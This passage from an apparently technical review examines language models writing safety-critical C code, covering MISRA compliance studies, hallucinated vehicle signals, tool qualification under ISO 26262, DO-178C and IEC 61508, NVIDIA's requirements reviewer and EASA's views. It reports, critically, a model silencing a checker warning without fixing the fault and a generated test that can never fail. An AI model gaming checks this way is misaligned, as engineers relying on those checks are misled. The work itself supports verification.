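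A violation is also not necessarily a mistake. Rule 11.4 advises against converting numbers into memory addresses, but a program sometimes has to do this to reach a hardware register. Bagnara and colleagues say MISRA C is meant to prevent errors, not find bugs. A programmer may use a dangerous construct if it is necessary and safe and a colleague can quickly confirm both.

A clean report also does not show that the code meets its requirement. Suppose a language model writes the spoiler decision from the first section without brackets, as `armed && weight || spinning`. An advisory rule recommends brackets wherever a reader might mistake the order of evaluation, so the checker issues a warning. The language model then changes the line to `(armed && weight) || spinning`. This removes the warning but does not change the program's behaviour, so it is still the faulty version that passed all four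 MC/DC tests in the first section. The correct version, `armed && (weight || spinning)`, also satisfies the rule, and the checker cannot determine which version is correct because it has no access to the requirement.

MathWorks' *Developing a MISRA C Standard Compliance Statement* states that following the guidelines does not guarantee a safe system, and that departing from some of them does not make a system unsafe.

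### Counting violations

Umer asked the free web versions of five chatbots for C++ code that implemented popular checksum algorithms and was "100% compliant" with MISRA C++. A checksum is a short number calculated from a message so that the receiver can detect corruption. Umer then ran a commercial rule checker, PC-lint Plus, on the five programs, each 52 to 69 lines long, using the 2008 edition of the standard. None was compliant:

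| Chatbot | Violations | Did it compile? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | No, two errors |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

The program with the fewest violations was the only one that did not compile. The totals also depend heavily on how the tool counts. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data, because the checker flagged the number format of each value in a list. When Umer quoted a specific violation back to ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Gemini, the chatbot corrected it.

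*Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026), a technical report from Middle East Technical University, repeated the exercise in C with newer systems and also ran the code. In December 2025, Öztop gave six systems two tasks, three times each, which produced 36 files. Both prompts required full compliance with MISRA C.

The easier task was a checksum called CRC16, which programmers have published in countless versions. The files averaged between 0.3 and 2.3 violations, depending on the system, and all the systems eventually produced working code. The harder task was an encoder for COBS, a method of rewriting a message so that it contains no zero bytes, which leaves zero free to mark the end of the message. An encoder has to keep track of positions in memory and avoid writing past the end of a buffer. The results were much worse:

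| System | Violations per file | Runs that worked at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 2 of 3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

Again the cleanest code was the least reliable. Öztop suggests that Claude (labelled version 5.5, probably a slip for 4.5) may have favoured the coding standard over the algorithm's logic, but three runs are too few to establish that. DeepSeek's one failure was in the test it wrote for its own code, so its encoder may have been correct.

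The kinds of violation matter more than the totals. Just over half of the 132 violations in the COBS files were of Rule 15.5, that a function should have a single exit at its end. Programmers often leave a function early when they detect an error, and language models have learned to do the same. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 Rule 15.5* explains that early exits can unintentionally skip later code and make it harder to see what a function has changed. The rule is only advisory, although Öztop calls early exits strictly prohibited.

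Three other violations were far more serious, because the code could calculate an address outside the memory it was supposed to use. All three were in decoders that ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot had added without being asked, apparently to test their encoders. In a certified project, someone would have to trace that extra code to a requirement or remove it.

Explicit instructions can greatly reduce the number of violations. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* describes a larger experiment with 26 C++ tasks, four language models and 20 runs per condition. The models included GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5, all released in 2025. Without added instructions, they produced 23 to 29 violations of the 2023 edition of MISRA C++ per thousand lines. The researchers then identified the rules each model broke most often and added short instructions about the top three, five or ten to its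 prompt.

Violations fell by between 44% and 83%, so the 83% in the paper's title is the best result, not the average. GPT-5 and o3 reached about four violations per thousand lines. Some of the improvement may come from easy fixes. The most common violation at the start was of an advisory rule that discourages C++'s standard names for integer types, and fixing it only requires replacing one name with another. Significantly fewer programs passed their functional tests in two conditions, GPT-4.1 with three rules and o3 with ten.

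A more useful measure is the share of programs that both work and comply with the MISRA rules. *CertiCoder*, by Gou, Yao and colleagues, reports this share for C solutions to programming-contest problems. The share was close to zero for small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open language models from 2024, before they were given special training in the rules.

Results also vary widely between tasks. In *Generating Safety-Critical Automotive C-programs using LLMs with Formal Verification*, ten language models wrote C programs for three automotive modules, with four styles of prompt. Of 800 attempts at each module, 540 were functionally correct for one module, but only 59 and 46 for the other two. An average over the three would therefore be a poor guide to results on a fourth. The programs often met the non-functional requirements, which an industrial static analyser helped to assess.

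Most of these language models are now well out of date. The newest ones with a published MISRA count appear to be those that Öztop tested in December 2025, and current ones would probably do better on such short exercises. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, from late 2026, studied how language models respond to warnings from security checkers, which use different rules from MISRA's. The models tended to follow a warning even when the task required the flagged behaviour, and so broke the program. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most recent model named in the study, did this less and often kept the required behaviour. If a language model responded similarly to MISRA warnings, it could remove an address conversion that a routine needs to reach its hardware.

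### Real signals, wrong signals

Generated code can also fail because of hallucinations, which are references to things that do not exist. These are a particular risk in cars, where software communicates through thousands of named signals that rarely appear in public code.

*Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, OpenAI's Codex and seven small, locally run language models. Each model had to write a simple Python program that switches off the windscreen wipers when the bonnet is open. The program had to use the Vehicle Signal Specification, an industry catalogue of signal names. After each failed attempt, the researchers returned the error messages and asked for a repair.

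With a one-line prompt, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex all used signals that did not exist, and none produced a working program in five attempts. When the prompt included a list of 20 real signals, all three used only signals from the list but chose the wrong one, `Wiping.System.Mode` instead of `Wiping.Mode`. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o succeeded only when the prompt also contained a partly written program, after one repair and two repairs respectively. Codex never succeeded, and its output eventually stated that the task was impossible with the signals provided. The seven small language models produced nothing usable with any prompt.

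An invented signal is usually less dangerous than a real but wrong one, because it stops the program with an error the first time anyone runs it, while the wrong one may cause no error. In several of Codex's attempts, the program ran but the wipers stayed on with the bonnet open. A MISRA checker would not catch this, since the wrong signal name is as valid in code as the right one. To find the mistake, someone has to test the behaviour or compare the signal with the requirement.

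One remedy is to search the catalogue automatically and give the language model only the relevant entries. Petrovic and colleagues, from the same Munich group, did this in the event-chain work described in the previous section and report valid signal use in an emergency braking example. This is a sensible precaution, but Pavel's experiment suggests that similar names can cause confusion even in a list of 20.

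### Generated code and production code at AUMOVIO

Neither Umer nor Öztop had engineers write the same functions for comparison. Human code breaks rules too, and exida recalls a project in which the first run of a static analysis tool produced thousands of warnings. In October 2026, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and the automotive supplier AUMOVIO published *Generation and Verification*, which compares generated code with code already in production vehicles.

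They started with C and C++ code from several of AUMOVIO's active projects. A data pipeline split it into individual functions and attached the information a developer would need to write each one: its name, inputs and outputs, its documentation, the other functions it could call, and any diagram of its intended behaviour. AUMOVIO's programmers cite requirement numbers in their comments, so the pipeline could also fetch the full text of each requirement from the company's database. One of the functions, rated ASIL D, must check that engine speed is between 800 and 6,000 rpm and that the coolant is no hotter than 110 °C.

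The pipeline corrected mismatched interfaces and discarded functions with incomplete documentation, which left more than 6,000 functions. The researchers held back 822 of these for evaluation, 574 in C and 248 in C++.

The researchers tried two ways of adapting a language model to this work. Prompt engineering leaves the model unchanged and puts all the information and the coding rules in the prompt. Fine-tuning also trains the model on AUMOVIO's existing functions. The researchers used both methods with Qwen3-32B, an open model, and fine-tuned a second version on a "curated" set without near-duplicates. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon Nova Pro with prompts only. All three models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

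The resulting assistant has three tools. *Generate* writes a function, *edit* changes one, and *verify* checks code against the rules. Most coding assistants control when their work is checked, but here developers can also run *verify* directly on any code. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that a check is unreliable if the assistant can skip it, and that the language model that wrote a function is poorly suited to judging whether it needs checking.

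For scoring, the researchers wrote their own rules, inspired by MISRA and by AUTOSAR, a set of automotive software standards. The coding rules cover matters such as checking a memory address before using it, while the architecture rules concern software layers and interfaces. The checkers search for patterns in the text. They cannot follow data through a program, so the researchers left out every rule that would require it. The table gives average violations per function:

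| Source of the code | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on curated data | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, prompted | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
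| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In C, every language model scored better than the engineers. Zinovyeva and colleagues examined the code and concluded that the scores reflected coding style. Generated functions check almost everything. For example, a generated function that receives the address of engine data first confirms that the address is not null. Engineers often omit this check because the calling function has already made it or the design guarantees a valid address. The pattern checker examines only one function at a time, so it counts the omission as a violation whether or not the program is safe.

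The extra checks take up memory and complicate the analysis of how long the code takes to run. They can also make testing harder, because a check that can never fail creates a branch that no realistic test will reach, which the team would have to explain under DO-178C.

The comparison also favours the language models because their prompts included the scoring rules, with examples of good and bad code, whereas the engineers had written their functions before the assistant existed. In C++, where the rules depend more on AUMOVIO's own conventions, the engineers had the fewest coding violations. Only the version fine-tuned on curated data had fewer architecture violations than the engineers, by 0.04 per function.

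Other researchers found the opposite pattern in C. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) tested language models on changes that people had already made to open-source projects, using static analysis to look for faults such as unsafe conversions and null pointer dereferences. GPT-4o's code had 159 issues, 160% more than the human code, and Ministral3's had 188. Qwen3-Coder's had 13% fewer than the human code, but 44 of its changes were empty or incomplete. The choice of rules, tasks and prompts can evidently determine whether human or generated code looks better.

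The most serious limitation of the AUMOVIO study is that it did not test functional correctness. The researchers did not run unit tests on the generated functions or check them against the requirements in their prompts, and they did not report whether the functions compiled. A function that accepted engine speeds up to 60,000 rpm instead of 6,000 would have scored just as well. The study is therefore not evidence that the generated C was safer than the engineers' code. It also comes from a single company that cannot release its code or rules, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

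### Nine developers, two weeks

AUMOVIO also had nine volunteer developers use the assistant for two weeks on their own production tasks and then answer a survey. On average, they rated the experience 3.89 out of 5 and the productivity gain 4.67 out of 7. Four used the assistant daily and four rarely.

Response speed seems to have influenced people's preferences. Six of the eight who answered preferred the prompted configurations. Some of these replied in about 15 to 29 seconds, while the fine-tuned ones took 85 to 94. Qwen3-32B with prompts, which had the best C scores, took 110 seconds. The two methods ran on different computing services, so the survey cannot show whether people preferred prompting itself or faster answers.

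The researchers highlight *verify* as the most-used tool, but it led by only one vote, with four of ten against three each for *generate* and *edit*. More interestingly, developers also ran *verify* on code they had written themselves. They trusted the output less than the scores might suggest. Only one said that generated code always conformed to the rules, while five said it did most of the time, two sometimes and one never.

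All of this is self-reported. The researchers kept no record of how often developers used each tool, how much they edited the generated code or whether any of it entered a product.

### What nobody has measured

These experiments mostly involve single functions or small programs on ordinary computers, and they do not measure several properties that matter in a finished vehicle or aircraft.

None of the studies reports a worst-case running time for generated code. A control routine usually has to finish within a fixed time slot, so its slowest possible run matters more than its average. Bagnara and colleagues note that programmers can roughly predict the speed of C code on a simple processor, but cannot predict its maximum running time on a modern multi-core chip without special tools. The AUMOVIO study reports times in seconds, but these are how long the language model took to write a function,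 not how long the function takes to run.

The studies also give no figures for memory use. MISRA C's bans on recursion and dynamic memory allocation make maximum memory use easier to calculate, but someone still has to calculate it and compare it with the memory available on the target computer.

Concurrency, in which several tasks run at once and share data, is harder still. MISRA added rules for it in 2023, according to eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, but they hardly apply to checksums and message encoders. In the automotive C study, programs that broke the non-functional requirements often did so by reading or writing a value more than once, which hints at trouble with concurrency. If the spoiler routine reads the wheel speed twice and another task updates it in between, the routine may act on two different speeds.

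Hardware interfaces pose a similar problem to the wiper signals. A rule checker can flag code that converts a number into a register address, but it cannot determine whether that address belongs to the brake valve or the valve beside it. Checking this requires running the program on the real device or an accurate simulation of it.

Researchers have studied whole-system behaviour least. Kirchner and Knoll tested their cruise control in a simulated car, but the MISRA studies examined code in isolation. A function can pass every rule and every unit test and still cause a failure when it receives old data, restarts after a power cut or conflicts with another function over control of the brakes.

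## Must a language model be qualified as a development tool?

Generated code can pass a rule checker and still do the wrong thing, so someone has to verify it. A manufacturer could avoid much of this work by showing once that a language model is trustworthy and then relying on its output. Tool qualification is the recognised way to show this for conventional code generators and testing tools.

A tool needs qualification to the extent that people rely on its output without checking it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from the user group for DO-178C, applies this principle to aviation. A tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output and it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires. It doesn't need qualification if the team verifies the output independently, or doesn't use the tool to show compliance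 with any objective.

A faulty compiler could corrupt a program, but aerospace projects typically leave the compiler unqualified because they test the compiled software anyway. By contrast, a generator that turns diagrams into Level A source code needs the highest level of qualification if nobody compares the code with the diagrams.

The evidence a tool needs therefore depends on how it is used. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) gives the example of a MISRA checker, which needs stronger evidence if a team uses its clean reports to justify skipping tests. Bagnara, whose company makes such a checker, adds that users can qualify a tool only for their own context, and calls talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax.

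### Impact and detection in ISO 26262

Under ISO 26262, a team rates each use of a tool on two scales. Tool impact is TI1 if the tool can neither introduce an error into the safety-related product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 if it can do either. Tool error detection expresses the team's confidence that its process will prevent or catch the tool's errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else. The two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL):

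| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* explains that tools at TCL1 need no qualification, while tools at TCL2 and TCL3 do. The name is confusing because sources read the scale in opposite directions. Bagnara treats the level as how much confidence the team needs to establish in a tool, which makes TCL1 low, whereas Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* calls TCL1 the highest level. On either reading, TCL1 doesn't mean that a tool is good, since a tool that is wrong half the time can be TCL1 if the team is sure to notice every mistake.

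For a TCL3 tool at ASIL C or D, ISO 26262 highly recommends two qualification methods: validating the tool, or showing that its maker developed it according to a safety standard. It less strongly recommends evaluating the maker's development process or drawing on a record of successful use. To validate a tool, the user tests it against its functional specification, in the user's environment and in the exact configuration the project will use. Bagnara says this takes thousands of tests for a MISRA checker and tens of thousands for a compiler.

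### Three criteria and five levels in aviation

DO-178C combines three criteria with the software level to set a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The table is based on LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: its output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
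| Criterion 2: it could miss an error, and the team uses its results to justify reducing some other process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: it could miss an error, but the team claims credit only for the check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion document, DO-330, sets the objectives for each level. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has only 14. At TQL-5 the applicant treats the tool as a black box and needs no record of how its maker developed it.

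Criterion 2 exists because DO-178C relies on several layers of verification. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that using a tool in this way removes one of those layers. A checker that confirms compliance with the coding standard falls under criterion 3. If the team also uses a clean report to justify skipping another verification step, the checker falls under criterion 2. At Levels A and B, it then needs requirements that describe all its functions, more detail about its architecture, and evidence that it meets those requirements. If its maker cannot supply these, the team may still qualify it at TQL-5, but can claim credit only for the check itself.

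### Three classes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sorts offline tools, meaning those that engineers use during development, by what they can do to the software. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a presentation named after the standard, gives examples of each class:

| Class | Effect on the software | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output cannot contribute to the executable code | Text editor, requirements tool without code generation |
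| T2 | It could fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one | Static analyser, coverage tool |
| T3 | Its output can contribute to the executable code, directly or indirectly | Optimising compiler |

For a T3 tool, the team needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. The team must also have effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults could cause, and must qualify each new version.

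Unlike ISO 26262, this classification does not consider how likely someone is to catch the tool's errors. EL-Sayed also criticises it because its requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not scale with the SIL, and because it requires no analysis of the risks from tool errors. A requirements tool in class T1 therefore needs no safeguards, even if its mistakes could indirectly affect safety.

A third edition should change this. IEC (2026) lists new requirements for offline tools among the edition's main changes, and voting closed on 13 November 2026. In the draft that EL-Sayed described, a team assigns a tool one of four levels of required confidence, based on the tool's impact, the seriousness of the safety function and the chance of detecting an error. A code generator used where the safety impact is highest needs level 1 if the team can detect its errors directly in its output, level 3 if the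 team can detect them only in something derived from that output, and level 4 otherwise.

For generated code, reading the source would presumably count as direct detection, while testing the compiled program would not. A team that tested the program without reading the code would then have to prove much more about the tool.

### Code, tests and comments under each scheme

Suppose a team uses a language model to write the spoiler routine from the first section, write its tests, or comment on its requirements without changing them. The routine would be Level A software. The ISO 26262 column assumes a comparable function in a car.

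| Use | ISO 26262 | DO-178C, Level A | IEC 61508, second edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code | TI2, with the TCL depending on the checks | Criterion 1, TQL-1; none if the team verifies all the code | T3 |
| Writes tests | TI2, with the TCL depending on the checks | Criterion 3, TQL-5, or criterion 2, TQL-4, if the results justify reducing another process; none if the team verifies the tests | T2 |
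| Comments on requirements | TI2, because it could miss an error; TCL1 if a reliable human review follows | None if the team claims no credit for it; TQL-5 if it replaces a required review | T1 by the usual examples, arguably T2 if it counts as verification |

Tests cannot introduce an error into the aircraft, but they can fail to detect one. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example of a generated test for a function that converts a raw sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its expected value by calling the function it is supposed to be testing, so it compares the function's answer with itself and can never fail. A coverage tool would still record that the test exercised the code.

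If nobody reads the tests that a language model writes, the model needs qualification, but usually only at TQL-5. This would be possible even if the details of its training are secret, because TQL-5 requires no record of how the tool was developed. The team would still have to define what the model must do when it writes tests and show that it does so reliably.

The third use is the least demanding only while the language model does nothing but comment. The Forum for Aeronautical Software includes requirements among the outputs that fall under criterion 1. If an engineer pastes a suggested rewording into the requirements and nobody verifies it, the language model could introduce an error into the airborne software. Under IEC 61508, the same rewording could contribute indirectly to the executable code, which would put the tool in class T3.

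### Obstacles to qualifying a code generator

*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* argues that using a language model to generate safety-critical code would require the strictest category of qualification. In slides on DO-178C and the European space standards (ECSS), Seres states that DO-330 qualification is "currently not feasible for LLMs". The slides do not explain why, and Seres's company, Astra Labs, sells a system for managing AI-assisted work without such qualification. But the standards themselves give good reasons to accept Seres's claim for code generators.

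The most basic problem is that a language model has no complete specification. A compiler's maker can test it against the published definition of the programming language. Nobody has defined the correct output for every prompt, so "write correct C for any requirement in English" is not a specification. Pothon explains that the tool requirements in DO-330 must cover every function and feature, including those the user does not need. They should also identify the ways the tool can fail and define its response, so that it does not produce wrong output. A compiler rejects a malformed program with an error message, but a language model may turn an ambiguous requirement into code that looks reasonable.

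Test results are harder to generalise when a language model's output varies. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes FORGE, a system in which Claude Opus 4.8 writes Java programs and mathematical verifiers check them. In five runs of the same chemical-detector task, FORGE needed 2, 2, 3, 2 and 2 rounds to produce a program that passed. Even with a frozen model and no randomness, the next requirement would be worded differently from those already tested.

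Language models also change quickly, and each new version needs requalification, which is slow and expensive, as *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out. EASA includes new tool versions among the changes whose impact a team must analyse. The team can do this only if it knows that the tool has changed and how. A company that uses a language model over the internet may know neither, because the provider can alter the model or the software around it without notice. Running an open language model on the company's own computers solves this particular problem.

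The missing development record remains a problem. At the higher qualification levels, DO-330 requires the tool's maker to supply plans, requirements, design information, test results and coverage analysis. AI companies do not develop language models this way. Even with full access to the training data and the training program, an assessor could not trace a tool requirement to particular parameters.

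A record of successful use would have to be very long to substitute for qualification, even though language models have already written so much code. According to EL-Sayed, a team needs about three million hours without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that software fails on average no more than once in a million hours. By the same arithmetic, a team would need about 30,000 correct functions in a row to claim that a code generator makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 functions. Someone would have to verify all of them, and they would have to come from the same version on similar tasks.

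A narrower tool would be easier to qualify. Seres recommends training separate language models for specific uses and verifying each for its own use. A language model that only turned truth tables into C functions could have a complete specification, and a team could test it exhaustively for small tables. However, a conventional generator would do this with less trouble.

### Leaving it unqualified and checking everything

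The usual answer is to leave the language model unqualified and verify everything it produces, which the aviation rules clearly allow. Seres adds that the team must be able to identify all AI-generated material and must record whether someone has reviewed it. Otherwise, unverified output could go unnoticed among work that people assume an engineer wrote.

An unqualified language model saves effort mainly in writing, because the team must still do every review and test. This includes comparing the code with the diagram, which a qualified code generator would let the team skip.

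Compilers are the usual precedent for this approach, but testing can leave parts of their output unchecked. Bagnara reports that unit tests with full MC/DC coverage of the source may achieve only 50% to 80% coverage of the resulting assembly code. The compiler can add branches when it optimises a program, and the tests may never reach them. Teams accept these gaps partly because good compilers have a long record and a clear specification, and a language model has neither.

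Companies will want to automate the checks as well. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes a set of tools for ISO 26262 in which AI designs the architecture, writes the code and tests, and carries out reviews. Static analysis and coverage measurement then check the results, leaving few steps for people. Slotosch describes the idea as mainly theoretical.

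In such a system, confidence in the language model depends on the tools that check it. If those tools are unqualified and nobody verifies their reports, the team is still relying on unchecked output, now from a different tool. A second language model that reviews the first has the same problem.

An experiment with FORGE shows how much a chain of automated checks can miss. The researchers let the system stop once its code had passed the earlier checks, such as whether it followed the coding rules and had a link to every requirement. In each of the 15 runs, at least one of the three verifiers rejected the result. In eight runs only one did, and without it the system would have reported a faulty result as verified.

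FORGE's verifiers are mature tools, but they check formal descriptions that other programs extract from the Java code, and nobody has qualified those programs. If one of them lost a condition during the translation, a verifier could prove something that is not true of the Java code. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* therefore presents FORGE's output as evidence for a human engineer to review before relying on it.

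It is sounder to check the output of an unqualified language model with a qualified conventional tool. DO-330 includes guidance on using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. If the checker replaced a human code review at Level A, it would probably fall under criterion 2 and need TQL-4, which is demanding but feasible for a conventional program. The team could rely on the checker only for the properties it checks. For example, neither a qualified MISRA checker nor a qualified coverage tool would flag the spoiler routine with the misplaced brackets.

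### NVIDIA's requirements reviewer

NVIDIA has applied the ISO 26262 scheme to DCCC-SRS, a tool that reviews requirements but does not write them. Di Miscio and Saracino presented it in June 2026 in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*. The tool checks whether the software requirements for DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles, are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down from higher-level ones.

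It was built because there are too many pairs of development artifacts to compare by hand. Di Miscio and Saracino say that NVIDIA has thousands of artifacts and tens of millions of pairs that could need comparison. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of artifacts, so 5,000 artifacts give about 12.5 million. Reviewing them all manually would take tens of thousands of engineering days.

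NVIDIA's principle is that AI should be used to review work before it is used to generate it. The tool grades requirements and leaves the decision to an engineer. It cannot edit the requirements, so its mistakes can affect them only by misleading the engineer. Once AI reviewers have proved reliable, NVIDIA wants to use them to check work generated by other AI systems, with people overseeing both.

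To find where errors could arise, Di Miscio and Saracino divide the tool's operation into eight phases:

| Phase | What happens | Type of processing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The service starts and loads its configuration | Deterministic |
| 2 | It receives and validates a request | Deterministic |
| 3 | It retrieves the input from a knowledge base | Deterministic |
| 4 | It prepares the material for searching | Hybrid |
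| 5 | It combines the input data | Hybrid |
| 6 | Specialised AI agents analyse the requirements in several stages | Mostly language model |
| 7 | It stores the results | Deterministic |
| 8 | It adds the results and review records to an analytics database | Deterministic |

This breakdown confines most of the unpredictable behaviour to phase 6 and allows NVIDIA to test the conventional phases in the ordinary way. The risk analysis then identifies four errors that could reach the user:

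| Risk | Phase | Possible consequences | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: malformed input | 3 | False alarms, missed errors or unintelligible content | Prevention by the user and the input tool; detection by DCCC-SRS |
| R2: malformed output | 8 | Reversed verdicts or a corrupted file, which may force the user to abandon the review | Prevention by the user and at the database interface; detection by the database tool |
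| R3: false positive | 6 | The engineer misinterprets a wrong finding, leading to rework or a possible safety impact | Mitigation in the tool; workflow safeguards; detection in later development |
| R4: false negative | 6 | An error in the requirements goes unnoticed until late, leading to rework or a safety impact | The same as for R3 |

NVIDIA tunes the tool to catch as many real defects as possible, even though this produces more false alarms. It then tries to reduce the false alarms, for instance by taking a vote across several analyses. Di Miscio and Saracino argue that the remaining false alarms are a minor drawback, since an unnecessary second look takes little effort. They do not report how many defects the tool finds or misses.

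NVIDIA rates the tool TI2 because it could introduce or mask errors by influencing the engineers. It also rates the tool TD1, which gives an expected classification of TCL1. The use of AI has a separate rating, AI-TU1, because its effect on safety is indirect. NVIDIA bases the TD1 rating on the tool's design, checks on its input and output, workflow safeguards and error detection in later development, taken together. The tool's findings may only support a human review, and NVIDIA forbids using them as the sole evidence that the requirements are adequate.

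### Does human review justify high error detection?

NVIDIA's table lists the same defences for R3 (false positives) and R4 (false negatives). However, an engineer can see and reject a false positive, but has nothing to react to when there is a false negative. Thomas and Wagner raise this problem of observability, which makes TD1 easier to defend for R3 than for R4.

Later development catches only some of the missed defects. A programmer may notice that two requirements contradict each other, but tests written from an incomplete requirement will usually be incomplete too, as in the wet runway example in the first section.

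A tool can also be useful without meriting TD1. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 80% of the defects in a set of requirements. With the tool, the reviewer reads less closely and finds 60%, while the tool finds 70%. If their misses are unrelated, together they overlook 12% of the defects (40% of 30%), compared with 20% for the reviewer alone. But the TD rating concerns whether the tool's mistakes are caught, and the reviewer catches only 60% of the defects that the tool misses. The definitions of TD give no figure for "high", but 60% would be hard to defend. If the reviewer's rate with the tool fell below a third, the two together would miss more defects than the reviewer working alone.

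NVIDIA's argument from scale makes TD1 harder to justify. If there are too many pairs for people to compare, human review cannot catch the tool's mistakes on most of them. The best reply is that nobody would have compared those pairs without the tool either, so any real defect it finds is a gain. This is fair as long as nobody treats the absence of a finding as evidence that a pair is consistent.

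The TCL1 rating therefore depends on the rule against sole evidence. If NVIDIA follows the rule strictly, the human review has to be adequate by itself, and the tool improves the requirements without reducing the review that ISO 26262 expects. The classification will no longer describe how the team uses the tool if managers later cut the time for human review because the tool seems to work well, or if the tool begins to check AI-written requirements in place of a person. LHP, an engineering consultancy, advises companies to evaluate the TCL explicitly before assuming that a use of generative AI can pass at TCL1.

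NVIDIA could test its TD1 rating by planting known defects in a set of requirements, asking engineers to review the requirements with the tool as they normally would, and measuring the share of the tool's misses that the engineers catch. Di Miscio and Saracino report no such experiment. They expect the classification to result in TCL1 but do not say that an assessor has confirmed it.

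## What have regulators and standards bodies said?

NVIDIA can classify its own tool, but the classification counts only if the product's assessors accept it. Since 2024, aviation authorities and standards bodies have published a good deal about AI, most of it about AI that runs inside the finished product. They have published far less about AI that helps engineers write ordinary software, and none of it is binding.

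Only regulations bind everyone. A means of compliance is an acceptable way of complying with a regulation, according to The Air Current's glossary on AI certification. An industry consensus standard can become a means of compliance if the regulator accepts it, as EASA has accepted DO-178C. Proposals, roadmaps and discussion papers indicate what a regulator is thinking, but an applicant cannot show compliance by following them.

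### EASA: verify the output or qualify the tool

EASA's clearest statement on AI tools is one paragraph in a discussion paper it presented in September to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur (EASA, 2026).

EASA proposes that each area of aviation use a risk-based test to decide whether AI-based tools used by approved organisations, such as aircraft designers and maintenance companies, need qualification. A tool may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If nobody does, and safety-related work depends on that output, EASA says the tool should undergo qualification, with more rigour where the risk is higher.

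EASA neither bans AI nor exempts it from the usual checks, which is how DO-178C already treats conventional tools.

EASA describes the paper as a contribution to international exchange, and its wording ("may not require", "should") is open to interpretation. The paper gives no criteria for "fully" or "independently". Reviewing every tenth generated function would presumably not be full verification. Independence is harder to judge, because an applicant cannot tell from EASA's paragraph whether a check by the engineer who wrote the prompt, or by a second language model, would count as independent.

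EASA also says in the paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and warns that people may trust AI too much or too little. It means people who operate AI systems, such as pilots and controllers, but both points apply equally to a reviewer who approves generated code all day.

### European work on AI in operation

EASA's larger project concerns AI that pilots, controllers and other end users work with. It responds to the EU's AI Act, a law in force since August 2024 that sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. The project aims to meet those requirements in aviation and allow the use of AI across its domains, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for this rulemaking.

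EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1 in EASA's scheme) and AI that makes decisions or acts under human oversight (Level 2). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says the proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and that EASA will extend the framework to generative AI later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to the rules of each aviation domain, but its September paper lists only the first.

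NPA 2025-07 covers AI that performs a function in operation, and it defers generative AI, which includes language models. It therefore offers little guidance to a company that uses a language model only to write conventional code.

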